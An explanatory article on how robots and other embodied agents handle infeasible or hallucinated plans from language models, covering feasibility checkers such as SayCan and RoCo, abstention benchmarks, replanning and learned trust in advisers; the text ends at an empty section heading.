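# How embodied agents should handle infeasible or hallucinated advice from language models

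## Language models as advisers to robots and the ways their advice goes wrong

An embodied agent is a robot, or a simulated body, that perceives a scene and acts in it. Many such agents now act on advice from a language model, a system that has learned much about how people do everyday tasks from enormous amounts of text, such as that laundry needs detergent and that a fridge must be opened before the milk can be taken out. The model may write a whole plan, name the next subgoal or suggest a single movement. Some of its advice is sound, but some calls for actions the robot cannot perform or relies on objects that are not in the room, so the agent needs a way to decide whether to follow it.

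Robots take advice from language models because the models that move them well are poor at deciding what to do. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presented Google DeepMind's latest VLA in November 2026. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, attribute the weakness of VLAs to their training. VLAs learn mostly from short clips of movement, which are easy to collect, so they do poorly on tasks with many steps. Training on movement also tends to damage the reasoning ability of the model they are built from.

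*RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested robots in 50 simulated household layouts. In one test, the robot receives a description of the situation and the user but no instruction, and it only has to touch the objects that need attention. VLAs on their own still struggled, which suggests that poor manipulation is not their main problem. Performance rose substantially when a general-purpose model (in most set-ups OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra) handled planning or checking.

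### Three arrangements

In the loosest arrangement, a separate language model makes suggestions, but the agent chooses each action using its own policy, a rule that is usually learned. *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (Jain and Grossmann, 2025) describes an agent of this kind that learns by trial and error in a small grid world. Every few steps, the language model receives a text map of the grid, the agent's recent actions and the task, and returns a hint *h*. The agent's observation *o* then becomes {*o*, *h*, *h*_avail}, where *h*_avail indicates whether a hint is available. The agent is free to ignore the hint. Jain and Grossmann checked 30 hints by hand and found that only 73% matched the best possible action, even in this very simple environment.

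Other designers give the adviser more power. Siedler and Gemp (2025), in *LLM-Mediated Guidance of MARL Systems*, let a language model temporarily override the actions of a team of simulated firefighting agents during training. Advice also costs time and money. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (2026) separates the question of whether another response is worth that cost from the question of whether the agent should execute the action it recommends.

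More often, the language model plans and lower-level skills carry out the plan. The planner is usually a vision-language model (VLM), which takes in images and text and outputs text. A current example is Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans multi-step tasks and hands the motor work to a VLA. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) announced the model in July 2026, but *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) had already described this division of labour, with an "orchestrator" that issues instructions and an "action model" that carries them out.

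Hu and colleagues write this arrangement as two linked policies. The planner draws a subgoal *l* from π_VLM(*l* | **o**, *I*), where **o** is what the robot has observed so far and *I* is the person's instruction. The controller then draws a movement *a* from π_VLA(*a* | *o*, *l*), where *o* is the current scene. The controller doesn't receive the instruction, so it can compare a strange subgoal only with the scene. It also works on that subgoal for some time. When the planner steps in on a fixed schedule, Hu and colleagues recommend an interval of about four to eight seconds.

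They also found that the whole system performs worse when the controller follows instructions loosely. The worst of the three controllers they compared was a small one, even though it had extra training in the simulator used for the test. They attribute its poor performance to a weaker ability to understand instructions. Since this arrangement works best with a controller that follows instructions closely, something other than the controller probably has to judge when a subgoal can't be achieved.

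A VLA can also work alone, turning the person's instruction directly into movement. There may then be no written plan to inspect, and the "advice" is the instruction itself. Any refusal to act must come from the same network that moves the arm.

Most benchmarks on bad advice test planners and VLAs, typically by giving the model an instruction that it cannot or should not carry out. The results are only indirect evidence about an agent that must judge another model's advice. An instruction comes from the person the robot serves, and refusing it usually leaves the task undone, whereas an agent can reject an adviser's suggestion and still finish the task another way. The agent can also learn from an adviser's record over many suggestions, which a test with a single instruction and a single photograph does not provide.

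*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) addresses the question more directly. It gives language models evidence about an imperfect partner and tests whether they change how much they rely on that partner when the evidence warrants it, and keep their reliance the same when the best action hasn't changed. Of the seven models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol came close to the optimum, while others made systematic errors. The test covers cooperative work in general, so the results apply to robots only by analogy.

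### Advice that cannot work

Suppose a person tells a robot to put soap in the washing machine, but the room contains a table and a plate and no washing machine. This example comes from *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which constructs such contradictions to test how language models handle them. If a language model planning for the robot answers "walk to the washing machine, open the door, put the soap in", it has produced a hallucinated recommendation, which is advice that relies on an object, state or ability that does not exist in the scene or the agent. The advice is also an infeasible recommendation because this agent cannot carry it out in this scene.

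Infeasibility is broader than hallucination, because a plan can fail even when everything it mentions is real. *RoboGene* (2026), a system that generates practice tasks for robots, includes a checklist for weeding out impossible ones. In its examples, which involve ordinary objects, a one-armed robot cannot unscrew a bottle cap unless something holds the bottle, and no robot can fold a rigid object or pour from something that is not a container. These tasks lack an affordance, an action that an object and a robot's abilities together make possible. A robot with two arms might manage the bottle, so whether advice is feasible depends on the robot and the room.

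Plans also fail because a step is missing. In *Embodied Agent Interface*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested 18 language models on household tasks and counted invented objects separately from other errors. They reported rates of 45.2% for feasibility errors and 19.5% for missing steps. In a typical case of a missing step, the plan has the robot fetch something from a closed container without opening it first. Those rates are for models from 2024, but the distinction between missing steps and invented objects still matters, because an agent can repair a plan by adding a missing step but not by adding a washing machine that the home lacks.

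Conversely, a plan can mention an imaginary object and still be harmless. Chakraborty and colleagues took a task about putting books on a shelf and added a warning not to bump into the printer, although the scene had no printer. A model wrote "do not touch the printer" into its goal. The researchers count this as a hallucination because their definition covers any object in the output that the scene lacks. But a robot would satisfy that goal automatically, since there is no printer to touch. An imaginary object should affect whether a robot follows a plan only if the plan relies on it, and this plan does not rely on the printer.

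Researchers found early on that language models can write plausible plans that can't be executed. *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) asked language models to plan household tasks such as "make breakfast" with no further training (hence "zero-shot"), then tried to run the plans in VirtualHome, a simulated home. Of the plans from the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, human judges rated 77.86% as correct, but the simulator could execute only 7.79%. Much of the problem was that the models wrote free prose, while the simulator accepted only a fixed set of actions such as "open fridge".

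The remedy was to replace each step with the permitted action closest to it in meaning. For Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, this raised the share of plans that could be executed from 18% to 79%, but it lowered the share that judges rated as correct. Swapping an impossible step for the nearest possible one can make a sensible plan executable but cause it to do the wrong thing.

Those models received no images of the scene, so they could not determine whether the home had a fridge. Today's planners have cameras, but the cameras help less than one might expect. Hu and colleagues found that their robots did notably better when the planner also received a text description of the scene, even though the image already contained that information. The description was built from boxes that the same kind of model had drawn around objects in the image. One explanation they offer is that VLMs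 tend to ignore images as tasks get harder. A planner that ignores the image relies partly on what rooms usually contain.

### Eight reasons to hold back

Abstention means not carrying out an instruction, whether by refusing, reporting the problem or asking for clarification. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) sort the situations that call for abstention into eight categories. They use these categories to build RoboAbstention, a benchmark that pairs 1,250 images from robotics datasets with instructions that a planner should not carry out. They assume the robot has a camera and a gripper but no memory of earlier conversation.

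| Category | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing referent | The scene lacks the object | "Give me the rubber duck", with no duck there |
| Ambiguous referent | Several objects fit the description | "Move the wooden block", with several blocks on the table |
| Underspecified intent | The instruction leaves out which object or which place | "Move that over there", with nobody pointing |
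| Subjective intent | The choice depends on a taste the robot does not know | "Hand me my favorite drink" |
| Physical infeasibility | Size or physics rules the action out | "Put the keyboard inside the cup" |
| Missing capability | The robot lacks the necessary sense or limb | "Does the orange smell bad?" |
| Contradictory instructions | The requirements exclude each other | "Give me the red wooden block without touching it" |
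| False premise | The state the person wants already holds | "Turn off the monitor", when it is off |

The missing washing machine is a missing referent. It is also a false premise in the broader, more usual sense of a condition that an instruction assumes and the scene contradicts. Yeke and colleagues use "false premise" only for requests that are unnecessary because the result already exists. "Unnecessary" may be too mild for the monitor request, since the monitor is already off and a robot that presses the power button will turn it on.

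Three of the categories (ambiguous, underspecified and subjective requests) do not involve infeasible advice. A robot asked for a drink can hand one over, but it does not know which one the person wants. These requests make up 1,908 of the benchmark's 6,069 instructions, nearly a third, while only 50 are classed as physically infeasible. The headline result, that the best of six models abstained on 39.0% of the instructions under an ordinary prompt, therefore mixes two different faults, guessing what a person meant and planning the impossible, and reveals very little about how models handle physically infeasible instructions.

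### What a robot can do about the missing washing machine

The robot with the soap has five options. One is to follow the instruction anyway. In a hypothetical example from Chakraborty and colleagues, involving knives and a missing dishwasher, a robot that does this might put the knives in an empty cabinet or try to press buttons on a bare wall.

A language model can substitute an object in the scene for the one the task requires. In one experiment, a model was asked to turn on a washing machine in a scene that offered a bathroom and a shower, and it set the goal of turning on the shower. This is arguably worse than plain hallucination, because every object in the plan exists, so a check that looks only for invented objects would miss the error.

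A robot can search for an object it needs but cannot see. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the robot knows. If it has seen only one room of a house, the washing machine may well be in the next, so searching is sensible. Yeke and colleagues count 287 "search and act" responses from one model, GPT 5.4, as failures to abstain, because the model assumed the search would succeed and carried on planning. Their objection to that assumption seems fair, but it would not apply to a plan that includes what to do if the search fails. A benchmark of still images is also a poor test of searching itself, because the images cannot show what is in the next room.

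The robot can ask ("I don't see a washing machine here; is it in another room?"), which takes up a person's time and works only if someone is around to answer. Or it can decline, report that there is no washing machine and leave the soap where it is.

An agent with its own policy can reject the adviser's suggestion and carry on with its fallback policy, which is whatever it does when it rejects advice or does not ask for it. A VLA working alone may have no fallback except to stand still.

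Researchers disagree about how to keep robots from acting on a language model's bad advice. Some would add a feasibility checker, a separate component that tests whether the robot can execute a proposed action. Others would let the agent learn from experience how far to trust the model, following the advice that tends to work and ignoring the rest. A third group would have the robot ask a person whenever the model is unsure. Others would build models that decline to write bad plans.

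## The case for checks outside the language model

Designers who favour a feasibility checker let the language model propose a robot's actions, but have the checker, which does not share the model's errors, decide whether the robot carries them out. The designer can then use what the model has learned about a task such as laundry without trusting any single plan, because the checker rejects a bad plan and the model proposes another.

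Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues set out this view at length in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). In their design, the language model writes a candidate plan and a bank of critics checks it. "Hard" critics test whether the plan is correct, for example whether each action's preconditions hold by the time the robot reaches it. "Soft" critics, which can themselves be language models, assess qualities such as whether people would find the robot's behaviour odd. If a plan fails a hard critic's test, the model's next prompt includes feedback, which may be a bare instruction to try again or a list of every fault with a suggested repair. Only a plan that passes all the hard critics' tests reaches the robot.

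Any plan that comes out of this loop meets the hard critics' conditions, however poor the model is at planning, but the loop may produce no plan at all. Kambhampati and colleagues tested it with VAL, a program that checks plans against a formal description of the available actions. Within 15 rounds of revision, success rose to 82% in Blocks World, a puzzle about stacking blocks. Success reached only about 10% in a version with disguised names for the actions and objects, because the model rarely guessed a plausible plan.

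People help write the formal description once for each domain and clarify the goal once for each problem, but they take no part in the loop itself. Correcting plan after plan would take too much of their time. It would also make the results hard to interpret, since a person who keeps prompting until the plan looks right may be supplying the answer.

The claim in the paper's title is dated. It rests on results from models such as GPT-4, which wrote workable plans in about 12% of cases, and models have improved a great deal since. The argument for an outside check still holds, because even a planner that is right 99 times in 100 needs a check if the remaining mistake could scald someone.

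### Why a second language model is a weak check

Having a language model check the plan is simpler because it requires no formal description, but the model may approve invalid plans. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) illustrates this with an experiment that Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues ran on GPT-4 in 2023. GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 block-stacking problems at the first attempt. When an outside validator returned invalid plans for revision, 88 of the final plans were valid. When GPT-4 judged and revised its own plans, only 55 were valid. It approved 38 of the 45 invalid plans and rejected one of the valid ones.

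A current model would probably judge block-stacking far better, but even a better judge can share the planner's blind spots, especially if the two have the same training data. Samani and Atkeson cite a study of molecule design in which every language model tested underestimated the same quantity, so weighting their predictions differently could not remove the error.

They separate requirements that have an independently verified mechanism from those that do not. The mechanism can work at three points:

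- A validator checks a plan before the robot uses it.
- A filter alters an unsafe movement as the robot is about to make it.
- A monitor watches the robot move and hands control to a fallback before it violates the requirement.

These mechanisms work the same way no matter how often the language model makes mistakes. Where no such mechanism exists, or running one takes too many resources, a system can still use a simulator or another language model as a check, though either can be wrong. It can also limit the risk in other ways. For example, the planner KnowNo asks the user when more than one action looks plausible.

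The soap instruction involves both kinds of requirement. A program can use geometry to determine whether the arm can reach the table, but it cannot look up whether the person would accept a hand wash in a basin. A feasibility checker can therefore support only part of the decision, and a fair test of this view has to consider how large that part is.

### SayCan: weighting advice by the chance that it works

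Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built an early and influential system of this kind, called SayCan. Their robot had wheels, one arm and a fixed list of short skills such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the apple". It chooses each step as follows:

1. The language model reads the instruction and the steps so far, then scores every skill on the list by how likely its description is to come next. It doesn't write freely, so it can't choose an action that the list lacks.
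2. A value function, a separate network trained on successful and failed attempts, takes in the camera image and estimates each skill's chance of success from the robot's current position.
3. The system multiplies the two numbers for each skill, and the robot carries out the skill with the highest product.
4. The system adds that skill to the text and repeats the process until the highest-scoring option is "done".

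The language model gives p(ℓ | *i*), the probability that a skill with description ℓ is the right next step for instruction *i*. The value function gives p(*c* | *s*, ℓ), the probability that the robot completes the skill from state *s*. Ahn and colleagues assume that a failed skill makes no progress and that a successful one makes progress with probability p(ℓ | *i*). So the chance that the skill advances the task is proportional to p(*c* | *s*, ℓ) × p(ℓ | *i*).

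Ahn and colleagues trained the value function with a reward of 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one, so its estimate of the expected reward can serve as the probability of success. The value function is therefore a learned estimate of an affordance.

Suppose the robot with the soap has "put soap in washing machine" on its list of skills because it learned the skill in another home. The language model might score that skill 0.6 and "find basin" 0.2 (all scores here are invented). No washing machine is in view, so the value function scores the first skill 0.02. It scores "find basin" 0.8 because the robot usually manages to find a basin. Multiplying each skill's two scores gives 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012 for the washing machine and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the basin, so the robot goes to look for a basin.

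The value function doesn't have to be very accurate here. The robot would try the missing machine only if the value function put the chance of success above about 0.27, since 0.6 × 0.27 is roughly 0.16. But because the two scores are multiplied, a low value doesn't always rule a skill out. If the language model instead gave the washing machine 0.98 and the basin 0.01, the products would be 0.0196 and 0.008. The robot would then try to use a machine that isn't there, even though the value function gave the attempt a 2% chance. Dropping any skill whose value falls below a set minimum would prevent this.

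Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, with three people judging each plan. It chose a correct plan for 84% of the instructions, against 67% without the value function. The gap was widest on 11 instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and the room, such as a request to put a can on the counter when the robot might already be holding it. SayCan planned 64% of those correctly, against 18% without the value function. When the researchers let the model write freely and then matched each step to the nearest permitted skill, much as Huang, Abbeel and colleagues had done in VirtualHome, the plans were correct for 74% of all the instructions.

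The SayCan robot completed 74% of the instructions in the mock kitchen and 60% in a real one. Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of the errors to the language model and 35% to the value function, which was supposed to catch mistakes. When a skill fails despite a high value, SayCan continues as if the step had worked.

### RoCo: five checks and a reason for each rejection

SayCan's value function produces a number, which cannot tell the language model what was wrong with its suggestion. Mandi, Jain and Song (2023), in *RoCo*, instead return a reason. They give each of several robot arms its own language model, and the models discuss the task until one of them summarises a plan that assigns each arm a subtask. The plan then goes through up to five checks in a fixed order:

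1. Parsing: does the text follow the required format and contain the necessary keywords?
2. Task constraints: does each action respect the rules of the task and the limits of the robot that will perform it?
3. Reachability: is there a set of joint angles that puts the arm where the plan wants it? The calculation is called inverse kinematics.
4. Collision: would the arms hit anything in those positions?
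5. Waypoints: if the plan includes a path, can the arm reach every point on it without a collision, and are the steps evenly spaced?

The order of the checks matters because each relies on the ones before it. A program can't compute joint angles for a target it failed to read. A plan to put soap in a missing washing machine would parse, but the task constraints would rule it out if they included a list of the objects present. Without that list, the reachability check would have no position to test.

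When a plan fails, the system adds the reason to every model's prompt and the discussion starts again. After a set number of failed attempts, the round ends without the arms moving, and a new round begins. The task fails if the robots run out of rounds.

Mandi and colleagues compared this with a version that discarded a failed plan without giving detailed reasons. Both versions used GPT-4 and ran 20 times on each of six simulated tasks. Giving reasons raised the success rate from 35% to 80% at making a sandwich and from 53% to 93% at sorting cubes. Three other tasks showed smaller gains, and sweeping a floor showed none. Both versions rejected bad plans, so the comparison mainly measures the value of the explanations, not of the checks. The version without reasons also had twice as many steps in which to finish, so its lower scores on the sandwich and cube tasks are stronger evidence that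 the reasons helped.

### Correcting the plan as the robot acts

A plan can pass every check and still fail because the gripper slips or someone moves the cup. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by describing the result of each step to the language model in words. One component reports whether the last skill succeeded, and another lists the objects in view. The planner can also ask a person about the scene.

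Inner Monologue tested whether feedback helps a language model plan, using the kitchen environment built for SayCan, where people sometimes interfered with the robot to make its skills fail. Across 120 trials, plain SayCan succeeded in 30.8%. Reports of success and failure raised this to 48.7%, and adding a list of objects raised it to 60.4%. Most of the difference came from the trials with interference. In those trials, plain SayCan completed none of the drawer tasks and none of the tasks that combined moving around the kitchen with handling objects. With both kinds of feedback, the robot completed 44.4% of the drawer tasks and 75% of the tasks that combined moving and handling. A person supplied the list of objects, so these results show how much accurate feedback helps more than they show how well a camera could provide it.

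Feedback can also lead the planner to a different goal. In one demonstration, the robot had to put two blocks in a bowl, but the researchers had made the purple one too heavy to lift. After the robot failed to lift it and the planner received a hint about the weight, the planner proposed finding a lighter block.

However, feedback does not constrain the planner. Huang and colleagues report that their planners sometimes ignored feedback and proposed skills involving objects that were not in the scene. A hard check would have blocked those proposals. Feedback can also be wrong. The robot repeats a finished step if the success detector misses a success, and continues as though an unfinished step were complete if the detector reports a success that never happened.

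In *LLM-Planner* (Song, Sadler and colleagues, 2022), a simulated agent follows a list of subgoals until one fails or takes too long. The system then asks the language model for a new plan and includes in the prompt a list of the objects the agent has seen so far. For example, if an agent looking for a potato has passed a fridge, the model can suggest looking inside it.

Unlike SayCan, this design does not require listing every possible skill in advance and scoring each one at every step. Song and colleagues point out that SayCan's tests involved only 15 types of object, and that the list grows quickly with the number of objects. It may also be impossible to write such a list for a home that the robot has not yet explored. In their design, however, the agent learns that a subgoal is infeasible only by trying it.

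The system in *Towards Failure-Resilient Lifelong Learning Agents through Scene Graph-Guided Proactive Replanning* (Yu, Chae and colleagues, 2026) tries to detect problems before the robot acts. Before each subtask, it turns the camera image into a scene graph, a diagram of the objects present, their states and how they are arranged. It compares this graph with stored graphs from earlier occasions when conditions were right for the same subtask. The similarity score averages how closely two graphs match in their objects, the relations between those objects, and their pattern of connections. If no stored graph scores at least 0.85, a language model examines the differences and decides whether to proceed. For example, a robot about to fry an egg would notice that the pan is dirty and clean it first.

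On 100 simulated failure scenarios, this approach completed about 72% of tasks, slightly more than the 68% or so completed by an existing system adapted to replan after each failure. On 150 further scenarios that Yu and colleagues designed themselves, the figures were 78.67% and 66.67%. Checking in advance is not enough on its own. When GPT-4o inspected the raw image before each subtask, with no scene graph, it completed only about 47% of the 100 scenarios, fewer than the system that replanned after failures. Because every scenario contained a failure, the results show little about how often the check would interrupt a sound plan.

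The system is also only partly independent of language models, because a language model verifies any scene that matches nothing in memory. Scenes it approves join the stored examples, so if it approves a bad scene by mistake, similar scenes will later pass without further examination.

### Agent2Act and the limits of geometric checks

General-purpose models can now direct a robot's movements themselves. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models in October 2026 on RoboColiseum, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks. Agent2Act, the software that connected the models to the robots, combines checking in advance with correction during execution.

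At each turn in Agent2Act, the model outputs an objective, several candidate movements, a gripper command and the result it predicts. Agent2Act tests whether the robot's joints can produce each movement and whether the command follows the required format. The robot carries out the highest-ranked candidate that passes. If none passes, the model receives the reasons and tries again. After a short movement, the model receives new images and a comparison of the intended and actual motion.

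| Model | Instruction following | Spatial reasoning | General manipulation | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.60 | 82.50 | 46.70 | 79.30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.35 | 78.33 | 45.86 | 80.42 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.50 | 77.71 | 40.01 | 70.40 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85.89 | 69.38 | 38.79 | 73.36 |

These percentages include partial credit for completed steps, so they are not success rates. Gemini 4 Argon ran with less reasoning effort than the other models because its responses were too slow. Even so, all four models did far better at following instructions than at general manipulation, which includes pouring, scooping and working with two arms. The leading robot policies on the same leaderboard scored between 63 and 66 on general manipulation.

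Huang and colleagues trace most of the manipulation failures to a poor understanding of affordances. In one case, the model tried to hold a pot with badly aligned grippers, then did better when the instruction explained how to grip the handles. All four models scored zero at stacking bowls, mainly because the robot kept failing to grasp the rim until it ran out of steps. Agent2Act's check could not catch this problem because it tests whether the arm can reach the rim, and the arm could reach it.

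Current models therefore make many of their mistakes in an area that the geometric check doesn't cover. SayCan's value function would be more relevant to these mistakes, since it estimates whether a skill will succeed and not just whether the arm can reach. But it needs training data on the skill, and it is less reliable than the geometric check. More than a third of SayCan's errors came from the value function.

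A strict check can also reject movements that would have been good enough. In a small comparison with GPT-6 Astra, Huang and colleagues replaced the strict joint test with one that allowed approximate movements. The strict version completed nine of ten tasks, and the lenient one completed all ten, including straightening an object, which the strict version had failed. Each task ran only once, so the difference could be chance. The difference in effort was clearer. Under the lenient test, the average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 46.9, and the average time rose from 32.5 to 48.3 minutes. Here the strict check mostly saved effort by stopping the robot from making rough movements that it then had to correct.

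A rejection or a failed attempt helps only if the model has a record of it. When the researchers removed the record of past decisions, the robot put a block in a box in two out of four trials, down from four out of four. In both failures, it picked up the block and then repeated the same failed attempts to place it.

The checker also has to match the robot's body. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on four simulated robots, and each robot needed its own model of joints and tools to turn the language model's targets into movement. With these models, all four put away chess pieces. On a real robot, the ARX Lift2, Astra picked up cups, stacked blocks and folded a towel, but it could not finish folding a more complicated garment.

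### Several robots and one shared plan

Some advice is feasible for one robot alone but not for a team, for instance if two robots need the same workstation. *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model, an optimiser or a simple rule can propose changes to the team's shared plan but cannot make them. A change takes effect only if it passes fixed tests of task order, the robots' abilities, their remaining energy, timing, reserved equipment and the boundaries of work already under way. If no proposal passes, the system makes no new commitment in that cycle.

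Tang and colleagues ran a medium-sized simulated construction mission 30 times with the gate and 30 times without it. The team made an average of 26.7 invalid commitments per run without the gate and none with it. A gate that works as designed should score close to zero, because the gate and the audit use largely the same definition of an invalid commitment. Task completion is more informative, because a strict gate might have stopped the team from getting work done. The share of tasks completed, after a penalty for violations, was 92.1% with the gate and 90.2% without it.

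Verification takes more computing time as the mission grows. It took about 16 seconds per run in the medium mission and 150 seconds in the large one, where it accounted for nearly all of the system's planning time. Tang and colleagues tested the system only in a simulation of high-level decisions, with no sensor errors or mechanical faults.

### What the checker leaves out

Samani and Atkeson observe that a filter blocks only the violations that its model can predict. The same limit applies to every guarantee in this section. VAL certifies a plan relative to the action descriptions it is given, and Tang and colleagues' proof that their gate preserves its constraints assumes that the information about the robots and the site is not optimistic. If a camera system labels a dishwasher as a washing machine, even a flawless checker will approve a plan to put laundry soap in it.

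RoCo's experiments with a real robot show how much a person's corrections can matter. The robot and a person sorted blocks together, and the main obstacle was mistakes by the object detector. When the person corrected the detector and the robot, they succeeded in 9 of 10 runs with blocks in random places and 8 of 10 with a fixed order, compared with 7 and 6 when the person let the mistakes stand.

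Defenders of outside checks can reply that a partial check is still useful, and that designers can add to it. Kambhampati and colleagues compare their critics to the specialists who review a NASA mission plan. Each specialist can only state that they have no objection from their own point of view, but together they catch much more than any one of them would. If a robot keeps dropping bowls, its designers could add a critic that checks grasps.

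However, someone has to build that critic and keep working on it. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that language models can help, and in a travel-planning experiment the models wrote working critics. This reduces the labour but makes the critic less independent of the model. A model that plans as if every home has a washing machine might build the same assumption into its critic. As a safeguard, they have an expert review the description of the domain, which seems reasonable because the expert has to do this only once per domain rather than once per plan.

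### Feasible actions that nobody asked for

An action can pass every physical test and still be the wrong thing to do. One substitution that Chakraborty and colleagues recorded was turning on a shower because there was no washing machine. SayCan's rule can even favour such substitutes. In the soap example, it chooses the basin because the basin is available, and only the language model's score of 0.2 reflects whether the person would want it.

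One reply is to check that the plan reaches the stated goal as well as that its actions follow the rules, as VAL does. If the goal is "soap in the washing machine", a plan that ends with soap in a basin fails. This works as long as the goal is right. In the shower case, the language model wrote the wrong goal, so a validator would have approved the plan for reaching it.

The goal therefore has to come from somewhere else, or a person has to confirm it. Kambhampati and colleagues have the user refine the goal with the model's help before planning begins. This is practical for a factory or a space mission, where people specify the job carefully and the robot does it many times. It is less practical for a household robot, because the instructions are short and informal, and the person may not know that the washing machine is missing.

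### Acts that cannot be undone

Replanning after a failure helps only if the robot can try again. A robot searching for a potato can, but Yu and colleagues point out that systems which respond only after a failure struggle when the failure is irreversible. In one of their examples, a robot making a salad puts sliced lettuce into a bowl that already contains wine. No later plan will separate them satisfactorily, and in a real home the same kind of mistake could involve bleach or a hot stove.

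Designers can match the check to the action. A robot can safely try a drawer to see whether it opens, but its plan should pass a check before it pours, cuts or heats something. A monitor that can stop the movement adds protection if it acts early enough for the fallback to work. This approach still requires knowing which actions are irreversible. A designer can label the obvious ones, but pouring water is harmless over a sink and dangerous over a toaster, so the right label depends on the scene, which the checker still has to interpret.

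After a checker correctly rejects a plan, the robot still needs to know what to do next. If the home has no washing machine, no revision will produce a good plan. RoCo's robots would stay still until they ran out of rounds, and the gate that Tang and colleagues built would commit to nothing. Both outcomes are safer than trying to press buttons on a machine that isn't there, but they leave the person waiting without an explanation, even though the checker's reason for rejecting the plan is what they need to hear.

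SayCan has the opposite problem, because it always carries out the skill with the highest product, however low that product is. A designer could add "tell the person there is no washing machine" to the list of skills. The robot can nearly always speak, so the value function would give this skill close to 1. To be chosen over the basin, the skill would need a score above 0.16 from the language model, so the decision to speak up would again depend on the model that proposed the washing machine.

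## The case for learning how far to trust the adviser

An agent that follows advice can observe the results and learn over many attempts when the advice is worth following, without anyone specifying beforehand what makes a plan feasible. In the RoboColiseum tests, repeated attempts to grip a bowl by the rim passed the geometric check, but the robot kept failing to grasp it. An agent that learned from those failures could stop taking that advice even without a check for grasps.

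The usual method is reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions and receives rewards, which are numbers a designer assigns to outcomes such as reaching a goal. It then adjusts its policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. An episode is one attempt at a task, and its return is the total reward from that attempt. Many agents also learn a value for each action, which is the expected return from taking it now and continuing from there.

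Rewards are often sparse, so the agent gets none until it completes the task or a large part of it. An agent that starts by acting at random may never get soap into a washing machine, leaving it no success to learn from. Good advice can lead it to its first successes much sooner. Because bad advice can steer it away from them, a designer has to decide how much weight the agent gives the advice and what evidence should change that weight.

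### Letting the adviser take over

The simplest rule gives the adviser full control for a while. In the wildfire simulation Siedler and Gemp used, three planes collect water and drop it on burning trees. Every 300 steps, a language model can assign each plane a destination, and the system steers the plane there, overriding the plane's policy. An assignment typically lasts about 200 steps. The planes share one policy, which learns from the whole flight, including the parts the language model directed.

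Siedler and Gemp tried two sources of instructions. In one version, a fixed rule sent planes to their closest fire, and the language model only translated this into assignments. In the other, a language model first wrote its own strategy for putting out all the fires. Without intervention, the average reward per episode was 238. With the 7-billion-parameter Pharia-1 as translator, it rose to 438 under the fixed rule and 372 under the written strategies. With Llama 3.1 8B, it rose to 376 and 331, respectively.

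In their summary, Siedler and Gemp credit the written strategies with the stronger effect, but in their results the fixed rule of flying to the nearest fire worked better with both small models than the strategies the models wrote. The adviser was also steering for much of each episode, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that the planes' own policy had learned more. The planes cannot refuse advice, so they will fly to a fire that does not exist if the model sends them there.

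*When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski et al., 2026) lets the language model override the agent only when the agent is unsure. The agent crosses a small grid of ice with holes in it and earns 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. To measure uncertainty, the method runs the agent's network 100 times on the same scene, each time with random parts switched off. It then adds up how much the runs disagree, which tends to be high in unfamiliar scenes, and how undecided the individual runs are. If the total passes a threshold, the language model receives a description of the scene and the agent's proposed action, and its answer replaces that action.

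This brought no improvement on new maps of the same size as the training maps. The agent alone already averaged 0.93 on six-by-six maps, while the language model alone almost never reached the goal. On transfer tasks to less familiar maps, the combination reached 0.95. The right threshold depended heavily on the adviser. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters needed a high threshold to suppress their unreliable interventions, whereas a model with 72 billion could intervene at nearly every move on one map size and still average 0.89. An automated search found these thresholds, so the agent learned nothing about its adviser.

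### Learning when to ask

Uncertainty is also an imperfect sign that an agent needs help, as Shihab and colleagues point out in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*. An agent may find a scene unfamiliar but not need advice, because every plausible estimate favours the same action. It may also know a scene well but face a close decision that a small error would reverse. Shihab and colleagues cite an earlier alternative, When2Ask (2023), in which the agent learns when asking for instructions is worthwhile.

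*LaGR-SEQ* (Karimpanal, Semage and colleagues, 2023) shows how an agent can learn how far to trust a language model. In one task, the agent has to stack eight cubes from largest to smallest. When a move improves the stack, a second learner decides whether to ask the language model to complete the pattern. That learner earns +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and 0 if it does not ask. If the answer is right with probability *p*, asking earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, so the learner comes to ask only where it expects a right answer more than half the time. When the answer is right, the stacking agent mostly follows it but still tries some moves of its own to learn about other states.

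This scheme needs a program that already has the correct stack and can grade the model's answer. A household robot has no such program for most requests. If it had one, it could use it to check whether advice is feasible, and would have little need to learn how far to trust the model. A correct answer is also not always useful, because the call to the model is wasted if the agent would have chosen the right action without it.

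The agent may also have a choice of advisers. In *WhatWhen2Ask*, an MIT thesis about robots, it can query an open model, BLIP-2, or a commercial one, GPT-4o, and it considers both its own confidence and the cost of the query.

### Hints the agent can ignore

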